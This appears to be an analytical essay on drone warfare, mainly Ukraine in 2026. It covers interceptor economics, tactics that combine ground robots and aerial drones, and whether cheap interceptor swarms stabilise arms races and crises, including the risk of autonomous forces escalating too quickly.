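At first, additional attackers get through at weakly defended points. Once those points can hold no more attackers, any others must go elsewhere, while the defence keeps getting stronger everywhere.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. A fully defended point must hold, and a large enough defender must be able to defend every point fully. While the defender is too small to do that, the attacker must be able to find the gaps. Finally, the attack as a whole must succeed if and only if it gets through at one or more points.

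They doubted that missile defence meets the condition about defending every point, because interceptors packed closely enough to form a wall would get in one another's way. For missiles they use a different formula:

**leakers that hit = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)**

A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor hits, and Q the chance that a missile hits its target if nothing stops it. If A is 100, D is 200, P is 0.5 and Q is 1, 25 missiles get through, as in the earlier example. If A and D both double, 50 get through. Growing both sides in proportion therefore favours the attacker, since a site can survive only so many hits.

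They judged the change from attack to defence "plausible but far from certain" for drone swarms. They reasoned that defending drones might bring it about because they could coordinate closely, hover in one area and take on several attackers in turn. Today's interceptors mostly can't do this, because quadcopters such as the Sting fly for only minutes and destroy themselves on their first hit, which makes them closer to missiles in these respects.

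The low price of interceptors improves the defender's chances. For the price of one Geran-2, Ukraine can buy 17 interceptors, which would destroy eight or nine Gerans at a 50 percent success rate. If each side spends $3.5 million, the attacker can buy 100 Gerans, and a defender that divides its money equally among ten sites can put 175 interceptors at each. If all 100 Gerans attack one site, about 12 get through.

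If both sides then double their spending, the result depends on whether the attacker can keep concentrating its drones. If all 200 Gerans can attack the same site, about 25 get through and the doubling has helped the attacker. If only 100 can attack a site at once and the rest must go elsewhere, each site has 350 interceptors against 100 Gerans and can stop almost all of them. Crowding limits ground armies, which need roads and space, but drones have much more room and can arrive in waves all night. Waves also give the defence time to check, reload and bring in reserves. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that several rounds of fighting would not usually change the pattern, but their model has only one round.

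Russia launched far more jet drones per day in late November 2026 than in September, yet slightly fewer got through. If both sides had grown in proportion, the missile formula would predict that more got through. The comparison is rough, and Ukraine's improvement may have come from better weapons rather than more of them.

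## How can flying drones and ground robots work together?

Flying drones see further and arrive sooner than ground robots, so armies use them to find targets, relay signals and strike. Ground robots carry more and can wait for days, which suits them to hauling loads, waiting in position and keeping up steady fire.

Sometimes a ground robot helps drones see. During one Ukrainian assault in a forest, trees hid much of a Russian position from the drones overhead. An officer who took part told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that an explosive ground robot destroyed part of the fortifications and cleared enough foliage for the drones to see the rest.

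### Four combinations

The simplest combination is a flying drone that watches over a ground robot. RUSI reports that Ukrainian units do this on supply runs, so the driver can stop the robot or move it into cover if the enemy spots it. A drone can also find targets for an armed robot. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) reports that the robot that held a position for 45 days in 2025 had drones constantly overhead, which detected Russian movements and passed the details to its operator.

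A ground robot can also carry flying drones forward and launch them. This saves the drones' batteries and lets their pilots stay further back, although the pilots' signal still has to reach the drones. Tollast writes in his RUSI commentary that the United States has launched 20 drones from one ground robot in a project on clearing mines remotely. But one hit can destroy the robot and all its drones, a loss of $27,000 for a $17,000 robot carrying 20 FPV drones at $500 each.

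Other ground robots defend against drones. In March 2026 the manufacturer DevDroid said one of its machine-gun robots had destroyed two Russian drones waiting beside a road, Khomenko reported. Drones in flight are much harder to hit. According to the Lowy Institute, Ukraine's 28th Mechanised Brigade in 2025 unveiled a robot armed with the Igla, an anti-aircraft missile that soldiers normally fire from the shoulder. The crew can stay under cover while the robot waits in the open.

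*Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) reports a Ukrainian air defence brigade's claim that its ground robot shot down a jet-powered Shahed-type drone on 23 November 2026. A longer-range weapon gives the robot's operator more time to hit such a fast target. A jet drone flying at 450 km/h towards a heavy machine gun that can reach 1.5 km is within range for 12 seconds, while an Igla, which reaches about 5 km, gives the operator 40 seconds. The robot is too slow to chase the drone, so it has to be near the drone's route already, and its operator needs warning from somebody else's radar. One kill is also a small number compared with the roughly 1,100 jet drones that Russia launched in a single week that month.

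Finally, a boat or an aircraft can deliver a ground robot to a place it could not easily drive to. In July 2026 a Russian video showed a Ukrainian bomber drone carrying an explosive robot, though the outcome is unknown. Euromaidan Press' *Some Ukrainian bomber drones aren't carrying bombs anymore. They're carrying robots* (2026) explains that air delivery can spare the robot a long, risky drive. The robot that attacked a Russian shelter with 12 anti-tank mines in January 2026 had to drive 19 km, with a risk of jamming and potholes all the way. A bomber drone could drop a bomb instead, but a bomb has to get through a bunker's roof, while a robot can drive in through an open door.

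According to Poritskyi, heavy bomber drones carry 5 to 10 kg. Even if the largest can lift several times that, they can airlift only a small robot with a charge far lighter than the 90 kg of explosive in those 12 mines.

### Five cases from 2026

All the favourable reports in this table come from the Ukrainian units involved, and the account of the failure comes from Russian sources.

| Case | Machines | Reported result | Who reported it |
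|---|---|---|---|
| Kinburn Spit, July | 1 boat, 1 ground robot, 1 flying drone | The robot landed and opened fire; its fate is unknown | 123rd Territorial Defence Brigade |
| Near Dobropillya, July | 3 flying drones, 2 ground robots | Five Russian soldiers died and both robots returned | 33rd Assault Regiment |
| Operation Vivaldi, May to September | Not published | Ukraine retook about 124 square km | Third Army Corps |
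| Near Lyman, November | 28 ground robots | Russian drones stopped the attack | Russian sources |
| Jet drone, 23 November | 1 ground robot | It shot down one drone | 208th Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade |

The Kinburn landing shows that a boat can deliver a robot, but provides little evidence about fighting. In the brigade's video, an uncrewed boat runs onto the beach and lowers a ramp. An armed robot drives ashore and fires at something beyond the beach, and the boat leaves. Soldiers from five Ukrainian intelligence units had raided the same spit in August 2024, as Bidochko recalls, so the robot did a job that people had previously risked their lives to do.

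However, it may have met no enemy, because Russian troops had reportedly withdrawn from the spit in June. *Ukraine Lands Armed Robot Ashore In Russian-Held Territory Via Drone Boat* (Newdick, 2026) suggests that the landing could have been reconnaissance, a demonstration or both. Reports also differ on basic facts. Newdick describes one boat and one robot, apparently from the Rys family, while Noone calls the robot an ARK-1 and Euromaidan Press describes several boats and robots.

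The action near Dobropillya is better evidence that the two kinds of machine can fight together. Five Russian soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and hidden in a few small buildings, according to Noone. Two ground robots with heavy machine guns approached and opened fire. A bomber drone and an FPV drone then finished the attack, according to razomua.media's *Instead of an assault group — a robot*, which appears to describe the same action.

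A third drone probably watched and directed the fire. In *The Ukrainian military has shown ground robots armed with machine guns*, Kramarenko quotes the regiment's drone commander as saying that his unit used quadcopters for this and used no artillery. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the Russians did not realise robots were shooting at them. When one soldier ran to a neighbouring building, a heavy drone hit him there.

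The target suited robots unusually well. Five isolated men probably had little support from Russian drones, and Ukraine needed only to kill them, not to occupy the buildings under fire. The robots' top speed is 7 km/h, so they would have been easy to hit if Russian drone crews had been watching the road. On 11 July the Russian defence ministry said its drones had destroyed two similar robots in another sector, near Orikhiv.

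Other units have attacked buildings in much the same way. Deccan Herald describes one attack in which a robot fired rockets at a school to drive Russian soldiers away from the windows. Two more robots then exploded beside or inside the school and set off the ammunition stored there. The building collapsed on at least nine soldiers, and a flying drone killed one who crawled out.

### The seven phases of an attack

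Capturing a defended area takes much longer than attacking one building. RUSI combined the methods of several successful Ukrainian units in 2025 into a seven-phase attack, which usually lasts five to ten days.

| Phase | Purpose | What flying drones do | What ground robots do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Find guns, air defences, drone pilots and supply routes | Destroy enemy reconnaissance drones, then search | No special role |
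| Isolate | Cut the area off from supplies and supporting fire | Lay mines on roads and attack vehicles | No special role |
| Degrade | Destroy command posts, ammunition and fighting positions | Strike with FPVs and bombs | No special role |
| Fix | Stop the defenders from moving | Stay overhead, often without a target | No special role |
| Suppress | Make the defenders keep their heads down | Attack artillery and drone crews further back | Fire from one side of the planned attack |
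| Close and destroy | Clear the positions | Watch the soldiers' movements and bring ammunition | No special role |
| Consolidate | Dig new positions and hold the area | Bring supplies and watch the approaches | Bring supplies and building materials |

Each of the first three phases takes one or two days. Once the weather and other conditions are right, fixing, suppressing and clearing follow in quick succession.

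Suppression suits ground robots because a gun that keeps firing gives away its position, which would endanger a human gunner. The robots set up to one side of the planned attack so they can keep shooting as their own soldiers approach, and they hold fire until those soldiers are ready. If nobody advances, the defenders can wait for the robots to run out of ammunition.

Soldiers then clear the trenches with grenades, supported by tanks and armoured personnel carriers. The vehicles kill defenders who show themselves and draw fire away from the infantry. With suitable protection, they can also survive hits that would destroy a small robot.

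Ukrainian officers told RUSI that losses in successful attacks of this kind are about 5 percent of the force in good terrain and 10 percent in bad terrain. Losses in unsuccessful attacks by other methods can reach 50 percent. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because failed attacks usually lead to heavier losses than successful ones, whatever the method. Another advantage is that commanders can stop at any phase if conditions turn against them.

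### Operation Vivaldi

In 2026 the Third Army Corps used ground robots earlier in an attack than RUSI's seven phases suggest. During Operation Vivaldi, in the Donetsk region, bomber drones dropped explosive robots more than 10 km inside Russian-held territory, according to a corps statement reported by the Moscow Times' Russian service. *Ukraine airdrops killer robots behind enemy lines* (Fahmy, 2026) lists their targets as command posts, shelters, supply hubs and river crossings. Attacks on these targets belong to the isolate and degrade phases.

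The robots penetrated Russian lines and cleared the way for infantry, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026), but soldiers still had to take the ground. This fits RUSI's scheme, in which machines weaken a position before soldiers enter it.

The corps's results are hard to judge. Fahmy reports that Ukraine retook 48 square miles (about 124 square km) and "took out" 3,000 Russian soldiers in an operation that lasted from May to September and involved more than 15,700 missions. *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* ("The first assault in history using only robots"), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, gives 176 square km and dates the operation to September and October. The larger area may include later gains.

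The airdropped robots are unlikely to have caused 3,000 Russian losses, although Fahmy credits them with that number. In the corps's 3rd Assault Brigade, only 2 percent of ground-robot tasks are combat. If the same share of the 15,700 missions were combat, about 300 were attacks, and each would have had to kill or wound ten soldiers on average. The 3,000 figure is more likely an estimate of Russia's losses to all the forces used in the operation, including artillery, flying drones and infantry.

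### Why the 28-robot assault failed

In early November the same corps sent 28 ground robots, without soldiers, against Russian positions near Lyman. According to 24 Kanal, 18 carried two AT4 single-shot anti-tank weapons each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate in the trenches. Russian sources said Russian forces stopped the attack with large numbers of FPV drones and air-dropped bombs. Axe also concludes that the Russian drones won, but nobody has published the number of robots lost.

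To use their weapons, 26 of the 28 robots had to cross nearly all the ground in front of the Russian positions. The automatic grenade launchers can fire up to 2.2 km, but an AT4 is accurate to about 300 m, and an explosive robot has to reach its target. At 7 km/h, the top speed of the robots used near Dobropillya, the last 2 km would take 17 minutes, while an FPV drone covers that distance in little more than a minute.

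If Russia sent 100 FPV drones and 30 percent hit, the middle of the range that Brovdi gives for both armies, the 30 hits would be enough to destroy all 28 robots, provided the pilots spread their attacks. To get 20 robots through, the air defence would have to limit the hits to eight, which means letting only about 27 drones through and stopping the other 73.

RUSI reports that Ukrainian units use jamming and gun turrets against FPVs. Jamming does nothing against fibre-optic drones, and it can cut off the attacker's own robots unless they use different frequencies from the ones being jammed. Turrets avoid this problem, but several drones arriving together can overwhelm a turret. Suppose a turret can hit FPVs from 500 m away and needs six seconds for each target. If the drones cover that distance in 18 seconds, the turret can stop three at most. Stopping ten at once would take four turrets,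 even if they never missed.

Four turrets would cost $600,000 at the Sky Sentinel's price of $150,000 each. The 28 robots would cost about $476,000 at the typical price of $17,000 each. The turrets could be reused if they survived, but they would have to move with the robots and would be targets themselves.

Attacking the Russian drone crews beforehand would probably be cheaper than stopping every drone in the air. This is the purpose of RUSI's first three phases. Destroying half the crews would halve the number of drones launched for as long as the attack lasted. Ukraine would also have to shoot down the reconnaissance drones so that the remaining crews did not know where to aim. It is unclear whether the corps did either before the assault. Axe (2026) reports in *28 Ukrainian Ground Robots Armed With Grenades And Explosives Rolled Out* that the Russian drones "were waiting" when the robots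 set out, which suggests that any preparation was not enough.

Axe argues that the defeat will make little difference, because Ukraine produces so many ground robots that it can soon repeat the attack and may succeed. Ukraine's orders support his argument, since 28 robots are about a thousandth of the number it ordered for the first half of the year. But if the robots had got through, they would have had 36 anti-tank shots and eight explosive charges between them, and soldiers would then still have had to come forward to hold the trench.

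### The OFFSET trials

The United States had already tried to combine far larger numbers of air and ground robots in DARPA's OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which ran from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to let a small infantry unit use up to 250 flying drones and ground robots in a city, covering about eight blocks for up to six hours. The robots would scout streets, surround buildings and search them before soldiers went in.

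The last trial took place in 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an Army base on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. One operator controlled 130 real machines and 30 simulated ones, according to the defence company Raytheon, whose subsidiary built the system. DARPA had wanted about twice as many real machines. The operator gave orders to groups, and software worked out each robot's movements.

The trial is good evidence that one person can direct more than 100 machines, but weak evidence that this would work in combat, because markers stood in for enemies and hazards and no one fired at the robots. Ukraine had fewer than a quarter as many machines near Lyman, but it faced a real defence.

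### Software, radio and people

Air and ground robots from different makers cannot always use one another's data. If a quadcopter finds a machine gun, the ground robot needs the location in a format its software can read. Ukraine has about 550 models of ground robot, so connecting each one separately to every type of drone would be impractical. Tollast argues that armies should choose machines that can share and update common software, and that this matters more than the shape of any one vehicle.

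For now, people do most of the work of coordinating drones and ground robots. Bidochko reports that, according to officers in the Third Army Corps, a shared live picture of the battlefield lets one officer coordinate different units directly, without waiting for approval from above. This works without common control software, but the officer still has to tell each operator what to do.

Radio is a harder problem, because every remotely driven robot needs its own video link. An assault with 28 robots needs 28 video feeds, plus those for the flying drones. Tollast says better signal management has made it much easier to run many drones close together. But it does not stop enemy jamming, and hills and trees block signals to ground robots more than to flying drones. Starlink helps with both crowding and terrain, but Russia now jams it. A flying relay can restore contact with a robot behind a hill,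 though the relay becomes another target.

The suppression phase RUSI describes makes this worse. Attackers jam Russian drones just as their own soldiers begin to move, but the jamming also makes it difficult to use their own FPVs, so artillery becomes more useful at that point. Attackers who relied only on robots would have to choose between jamming the enemy's drones and keeping their own links clear, unless their machines used fibre-optic cable or different frequencies, or navigated with their own software.

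Robots also need many people to operate and support them. In Ukraine, specialists in communications, bomb assembly, electronic warfare and engineering support each drone operator, Tollast writes in his RUSI commentary. A 2007 study predicted that one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, and Tollast says 100 is possible today. But Ukrainian ground robots still generally need a driver each. If that was true near Lyman, the assault took 28 drivers, about as many people as an infantry platoon, plus mechanics and drone pilots. The drivers could, however, work from far behind the front.

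## Would interceptor swarms make competition in autonomous weapons more stable?

Cheap interceptors can protect a single power station for less than the attack on it costs. This doesn't settle whether they would also make governments less eager to arm or attack. The answer depends on whether stability means that neither side gains by building more weapons (arms-race stability) or that neither side gains by striking first when war seems close (crisis stability).

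Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that arms races and the temptation to strike first can affect each other. The Cold War arms race produced missiles with several warheads each, which made a first strike more tempting. Fear of a first strike also helped drive the development of nuclear submarines.

Offence-defence theory holds that weapons which favour the attacker undermine both kinds of stability, because they encourage arms races and reward whoever moves first. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the theory in 1978, and *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) cites him among the theory's main sources.

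Jervis asked how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on attack. If the answer is less than a dollar, an arms race can settle down, because each response is smaller than the purchase that caused it. Suppose a rival buys $100 million of attack drones, the state responds with $50 million of interceptors, the rival adds $25 million more, and so on. Total spending approaches $200 million. If each response were instead 20 percent larger than the purchase before it, purchases would rise from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million and keep growing.

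He also asked whether a state does better to attack or to wait, given the forces it already has. If waiting is at least as good, a government that fears an attack can prepare for it without striking first.

### The case for interceptor swarms

The argument that interceptor swarms are stabilising has three premises:

1. Stopping one more attack drone costs the defender less than that drone costs the attacker.
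2. Enough of the defence survives a surprise attack to keep working.
3. Interceptors add little to their owner's ability to attack.

If all three are true, a rival gains little by building more attack drones, and a surprise attack achieves less. A weaker state can also protect itself without threatening a stronger one. When ten sites share a mobile reserve of Ukrainian-priced interceptors, the defender spends about 22 cents for each dollar's worth of Geran-2s in a raid. At that rate it could keep up with an enemy that spends four times as much.

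The first two premises come from an earlier argument about nuclear missiles. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down ballistic missiles. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze’s Strategic Concept* (2010), his arms-control adviser Paul Nitze said in February 1985 that the United States would deploy such defences only if they were feasible, could survive an attack, and cost less to expand than the attacking force they had to stop.

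The US State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) links these conditions to the two kinds of stability. An enemy that could destroy the defence would have a reason to strike it first in a crisis, and an enemy that could add missiles more cheaply than the United States could add defences would build more missiles. Soviet officials said they would do that, according to a 1985 note by the deputy secretary of state reproduced in the US State Department's *Editorial Note*.

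### Do interceptors pass Nitze's test?

Analysts in the 1960s found that American missile defences failed the cost test, because the Soviet Union could always restore the damage it threatened for less than the United States would spend to reduce it. One reason was that the Soviet Union could aim an extra missile at any city, so the United States would have needed extra interceptors at many cities.

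Interceptor drones do better, but not everywhere. If each one succeeds half the time, the defender needs two more interceptors on average for each extra attack drone:

| Situation | Cost of one more attack drone | Cost of stopping it | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 against one site | $35,000 | $4,000 | Yes |
| Geran-2 against ten sites that share a reserve | $35,000 | $4,000, if the reserve arrives in time | Yes |
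| Geran-2 against one site with $15,000 Merops interceptors | $35,000 | $30,000 | Narrowly |
| Geran-2 against ten sites that cannot share | $35,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Basic FPV drone near the front | $500 | $4,000 | No |

The case for interceptor swarms is much stronger for cities and power stations than for trenches. In a raid of 100 Geran-2s on one site, the attacker's drones cost $3.1 million more than the interceptors needed to stop them. That comparison leaves out radars and crews, so the defence is cheaper than the attack only if those and the defender's other expenses total less than $3.1 million.

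Radars are less likely to survive an attack than interceptors. Interceptors are small, and Ukraine spreads them among about 1,000 crews. There are far fewer radars, and they reveal their positions when they transmit. Destroying them would leave most crews unable to find targets, so in a crisis an enemy would have a reason to attack the radars first. To pass Nitze's test, a defence needs spare radars, kept hidden and switched off, as well as plenty of interceptors.

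### When does striking first pay?

Interceptors can make a first strike backfire. Suppose two rivals each keep 1,000 long-range attack drones in depots, and each drone that hits a depot destroys two of the drones stored there. Without interceptors, one side can launch 500 drones, destroy all 1,000 of its rival's drones and have 500 left. If the rival's interceptors stop 80 percent of the attack, only 100 drones hit, and they destroy 200. The rival still has 800 drones, while the side that struck first has 500.

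In general, an attacker destroys more drones than it uses up if:

**k × (1 − P) > 1**

Here k is the number of stored drones that each hit destroys, and P is the share of attackers that the defence stops.

| Stored drones destroyed by each hit | Share the defence must stop to make a first strike unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 5 | More than 80% |
| 10 | More than 90% |
| 50 | More than 98% |

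Spreading a country's drones among many small depots lowers k, so it can improve crisis stability as much as buying more interceptors would.

Ukraine's interception rates are also a poor guide to surprise attacks, because its crews expect raids. A country at peace would have fewer crews on duty. If it stopped only 60 percent of the drones in a surprise attack, the attacker would gain by striking first whenever each hit destroyed three or more of the defender's drones, because it would destroy more drones than it used.

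Interceptors might do the most good around nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer warn that small autonomous drones could attack nuclear launchers, command systems and antennas. They argue that the possibility of such an attack would make nuclear powers more nervous, even if the attack would probably fail. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, makes this fear more realistic. Interceptors that guarded such bases would put their owner under less pressure to use its nuclear weapons before losing them.

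### Will defence have the advantage?

Calcara and colleagues examined the engineering of radar and air defence and found that drones do not favour the attacker, contrary to what many writers have assumed. Being small, slow or low-flying helps a drone evade some sensors, but an air defence that combines many kinds of radar and weapon can still find it and shoot it down. They add that forecasters tend to assume drones will improve while defences stay the same.

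They also distinguish technology that makes attack easier from technology that makes it easy. A new aircraft that cuts the distance at which radar detects it from 300 km to 200 km still leaves the defence time to respond, but one that cuts it from 130 km to 30 km may not. A jet drone flying at 450 km/h covers 200 km in about 27 minutes and 30 km in four.

The study supports the case for interceptors less than its title suggests. It covers drones that weigh more than 600 kg at take-off, such as the American Reaper, while a Geran-2 weighs about 200 kg and an FPV drone only a few kilograms. It also measures whether air defences can stop drones, but not how much that costs. In 2026 the Gulf states stopped most drones but used up missiles they could not quickly replace.

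In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn doubts that autonomy has a single overall effect, because armies can add it to almost any weapon. Swarms may overwhelm air defences, but the same software can improve those defences. He expects defensive weapons to be cheaper because they don't have to travel and can be designed for familiar ground. Interceptors only partly fit this reasoning. They have to outrun their targets, and they are cheap mainly because they carry a small charge over a short distance.

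Kallenborn also suggests that autonomy could help the attacker, because a government that sends machines puts fewer of its soldiers at risk and so may be more willing to start a war. Interceptors do not reduce this willingness, and they may increase it if leaders believe that interceptors will protect their cities from retaliation.

### A dangerous period before balance

The online essay *Drone Wars Endgame* predicts that the defender would have the advantage in a war between two fully autonomous armies of similar strength. A machine that shoots from a tunnel or behind a wall is harder to hit than one in the open, and the attacker has to fly fuel and ammunition across defended ground. The essay also predicts a dangerous period before armies reach this balance, because they will improve at different speeds and wars often start when rivals misjudge each other's strength.

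The essay is a thought experiment, and some of its predictions have not held up. Its author acknowledged in December 2025 that drones armed with sniper rifles had not caught on and that missile-launching drones had lost favour. But its warning about uneven progress does not depend on those predictions, and a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025 gives the warning some support.

The exercise, Hedgehog 2025, involved more than 16,000 troops from 12 countries. In a May 2026 essay reprinted in DeLong's *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*, the economics writer Noah Smith reports that a team of about ten Ukrainians playing the enemy mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 other strikes in about half a day. Smith concludes that every army not built around drones is obsolete. But the NATO troops had parked tents and vehicles without camouflage, so the result reflects their carelessness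 as well as the power of drones.

DeLong agrees with much of this but says it is unclear what happens when both sides know how to use drones. He wonders whether the result would resemble the Western Front of the First World War, but fought with robots. Such a deadlock would favour the defender, though the First World War shows that it can be long and expensive.

Rivals may also stay unequal in how many drones they can build. The head of a Ukrainian drone company told Smith that Ukraine built four million FPV drones in 2025 and that China could build four billion. His figure for China is a guess by someone who sells drones, but no plausible cost advantage would let a defender keep up with an enemy that built a thousand times as many. Smith adds that China makes almost all of the world's lithium-ion batteries and the electric motors that drones use. A small country that relied on interceptors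 might therefore have to buy the parts from the rival it feared.

Taiwan is the obvious case, and geography helps it in one respect. The strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so interceptors based on the island with a range of 25 km could protect it but could not reach the Chinese mainland, and China could hardly mistake them for preparations to attack.

But the same drone maker suggested that China could bring drones to Taiwan's coast on cargo ships or uncrewed submarines. From a ship 20 km offshore, a propeller-driven drone flying at 180 km/h would arrive in less than seven minutes. A ship carrying 10,000 drones would be a very tempting target, since a few hits could destroy them all. In a crisis, Taiwan would have a reason to sink the ship before it launched its drones, which would give China a reason to launch them early. Interceptors could reduce the damage to Taiwan, but both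 sides would still have a reason to act quickly.

### Could interceptors become attack drones?

An interceptor has a camera, a motor and an explosive charge, so it could hit a truck instead of a Geran drone. Ukrainian units already use FPV drones against both reconnaissance drones and ground targets. A neighbour that saw 100,000 interceptors across the border might reasonably worry that they could also be used to attack it.

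Price and range make this less worrying. A $2,000 interceptor costs four times as much as a basic FPV drone, and much of that money pays for speed that isn't needed to hit a truck. An army that already has plenty of FPVs therefore gains little by using interceptors for such attacks. An interceptor with a 25 km range also cannot reach most of the cities or factories that a rival would fear for.

The factories and software are easier to convert to attack than the interceptors themselves. A plant that makes 1,000 interceptors a day could make FPVs from many of the same parts. Software that assigns each interceptor a different Geran could also assign each attack drone a different truck, and an inspector would see no change in the hardware. Altmann and Sauer similarly argue that whether a weapon is autonomous may depend on a setting on a screen. A rival therefore has more reason to worry about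 the industry that makes interceptors than about the existing stock.

### Could a shield help an attacker?

Opponents of missile defence have argued since the 1960s that a shield can help an attacker more than a defender. Suppose a country can stop 100 missiles and its rival has 1,000. If the rival strikes first, 900 get through and the shield makes little difference. But if the country strikes first and destroys 900 of the rival's missiles on the ground, it can stop the 100 that remain.

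The United States and the Soviet Union could each see this danger more easily in the other's defences than in their own. In 1985 the US State Department warned that Soviet defences could blunt American retaliation, especially after a Soviet first strike had weakened American forces. Yet in the same document it said that American defences would "threaten no one".

The argument is weaker for drones. An attacker would have to find most of its rival's drones first, and drones fit in vans, barns and warehouses. The rival could also retaliate later, because factories can replace many of the losses within weeks. Few governments would start a war on the expectation that a first strike would destroy nearly all of a rival's drones.

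Defences can help an attacker more directly on the battlefield. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on anti-aircraft missiles that protected its troops as they advanced. Kallenborn notes that autonomous defences could protect an invading army in the same way. The ground robots that failed near Lyman needed this kind of protection.

Cost limits the danger of attackers using interceptors against FPVs, because stopping an FPV costs about eight times as much as the drone itself. An attacker would gain more by shooting down reconnaissance drones, which are fewer and usually more expensive, because the defender's FPV pilots then wouldn't know where to aim. The Ukrainian attacks that RUSI describes also begin this way. An interceptor beside a power station is therefore more reassuring than the same interceptor on a truck behind an armoured brigade.

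### Does the race ever stop?

Davis gives two reasons to expect the competition to continue. One is what he calls the Red Queen effect, in which each new weapon prompts the other side to find an answer. The name comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as hard as she can to stay in the same place. In Ukraine, the two sides have often adapted to each other's jamming and drone control in less than 12 weeks.

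His other reason is Jevons's paradox. In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Davis argues that sensors and computers have followed the same pattern. A satellite-navigation receiver now costs 0.13 percent of what it did in 1980, so designers can put one in almost anything. Cheap interceptors may likewise lead armies to buy far more of them and to shoot at drones they would once have ignored.

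More weapons do not necessarily make an arms race unstable in the sense used here. What matters is whether the next purchase gives the buyer an advantage. Russia's change from propeller drones to jets allows a rough test. Jet drones reportedly cost several times as much, so suppose they cost three times as much as a Geran-2. With $3.5 million to spend, Russia would get these results:

| Drone | Number bought | Share that gets through | Leakers |
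|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 | 100 | About 10% | 10 |
| Jet drone, September 2026 | 33 | About 45% | 15 |
| Jet drone, early December 2026 | 33 | About 20% | 7 |

On these assumptions, in September the jet got 50 percent more drones through Ukraine's defences than the Geran-2 for the same money, but by December it got fewer through. If a jet costs only twice as much as a Geran-2, the two were about equal in December. The comparison covers only Russia's spending. Ukraine's improvement relied partly on F-16s and scarce missiles, which cost far more than interceptor drones.

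A new attack drone may therefore have an advantage for only a few months. Even that can harm crisis stability, because a government with a drone that its rival can't yet stop has a reason to use it before the rival catches up. Altmann and Sauer also argue that the prospect of a clear technical lead pushes states to develop weapons faster, which leaves less time to agree on limits.

Nitze's test can give only a temporary answer for the same reason. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner*, written in support of Reagan's programme, argued that critics' cost comparisons were out of date because technology and costs "do not stand still". Costs can also shift against a defence that is cheap today, so interceptors that pass the test against a Geran-2 may fail it against the next model.

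Davis goes further and rejects the whole debate about offence and defence. He argues that an army needs large forces both to take ground and to hold it, and that cheap drones inflict heavy losses on large forces in either case. He has a good point about soldiers near the front. But comparing the costs of attack and defence still makes sense for a power station hundreds of kilometres away, because the defender does not have to gather an army there.

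### What if the machines react too quickly?

Altmann and Sauer worry most about two autonomous forces deployed close together during a crisis. The forces' software might have only a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, and it could misclassify the glint of the sun as a rocket flame or a sudden turn as the start of an assault. If each side feared losing its swarm on the ground or in the air, a false alarm could set off real attacks before anyone understood what had happened.

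Testing would not remove this risk, because neither side can run its software against its rival's in advance. Altmann and Sauer point to cases in which separately designed programs interacted in ways their makers had not intended. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. Automated trading played an essential role in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed until automatic safeguards suspended trading. No authority can impose such safeguards on two hostile armies, as a stock exchange can on everyone who trades there.

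Cold War false alarms ended more safely. Missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, which gave people time to check whether an attack was real. Sunlight reflected from clouds caused one false alarm, and another began when someone fed a training tape into a warning system by mistake.

Interceptors often leave enough time for a person to approve a response too, since even a jet drone detected 30 km away takes four minutes to arrive. Approving hundreds of responses separately in that time would be difficult. But if two swarms 1 km apart approach each other at a combined 600 km/h, they meet in six seconds.

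Mistakes by interceptors are also less dangerous than mistakes by attack drones. If an interceptor rams a harmless drone over its own side's territory, the error costs a few thousand dollars and probably kills no one. Hitting a crewed aircraft would be far more serious, and air defences in Kuwait made that mistake three times in 2026. The greatest danger would come from connecting interceptors to weapons that automatically fire back at the launch site, because a mistaken interception could then lead to an attack on people. Altmann and Sauer note that some defences already target the source of incoming fire.

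Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement to keep autonomous swarms apart, but doubted that capable states would accept the loss of military power. Such an agreement might be easier to reach for interceptors, because a state could keep them 25 km or more from a border and still protect most of its cities, although towns near the border would be more exposed. Altmann and Sauer preferred a ban on autonomous weapons, and in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Sauer still held that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained autonomy outweighed its military benefits.

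Their argument about deliberate surprise attacks is more open to challenge. It assumes that swarms are very hard to stop because they are cheap and can attack from many directions at once. Good interceptors would weaken that assumption. They could therefore make a planned attack less attractive and an accidental one more likely. Which effect is larger probably depends on how close the two forces are and whether the interceptors can trigger other weapons.

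### What can Ukraine show?

Ukraine's experience supports part of the case for interceptors. As interceptors spread in the spring of 2026, the share of Russia's long-range drones that got through fell by about a third. Ukraine has a much smaller economy than Russia, so this is also some evidence that cheap defences can help a weaker state, although Ukraine also had Western weapons and money.

But the attacks continued. Russia turned to jet drones, and Ukraine had to adapt. This fits the Red Queen argument better than the hope that an enemy facing cheap interceptors would stop building attack drones.

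Deterrence is much harder to study in a war that has already begun. Russia invaded in 2022, before Ukraine had many interceptors, and by 2026 it had reasons to continue that had little to do with the price of a Geran. A government at peace has more to lose by starting a war. If it decided not to attack because of interceptors, there would be no raid to count and probably no public record of the decision.

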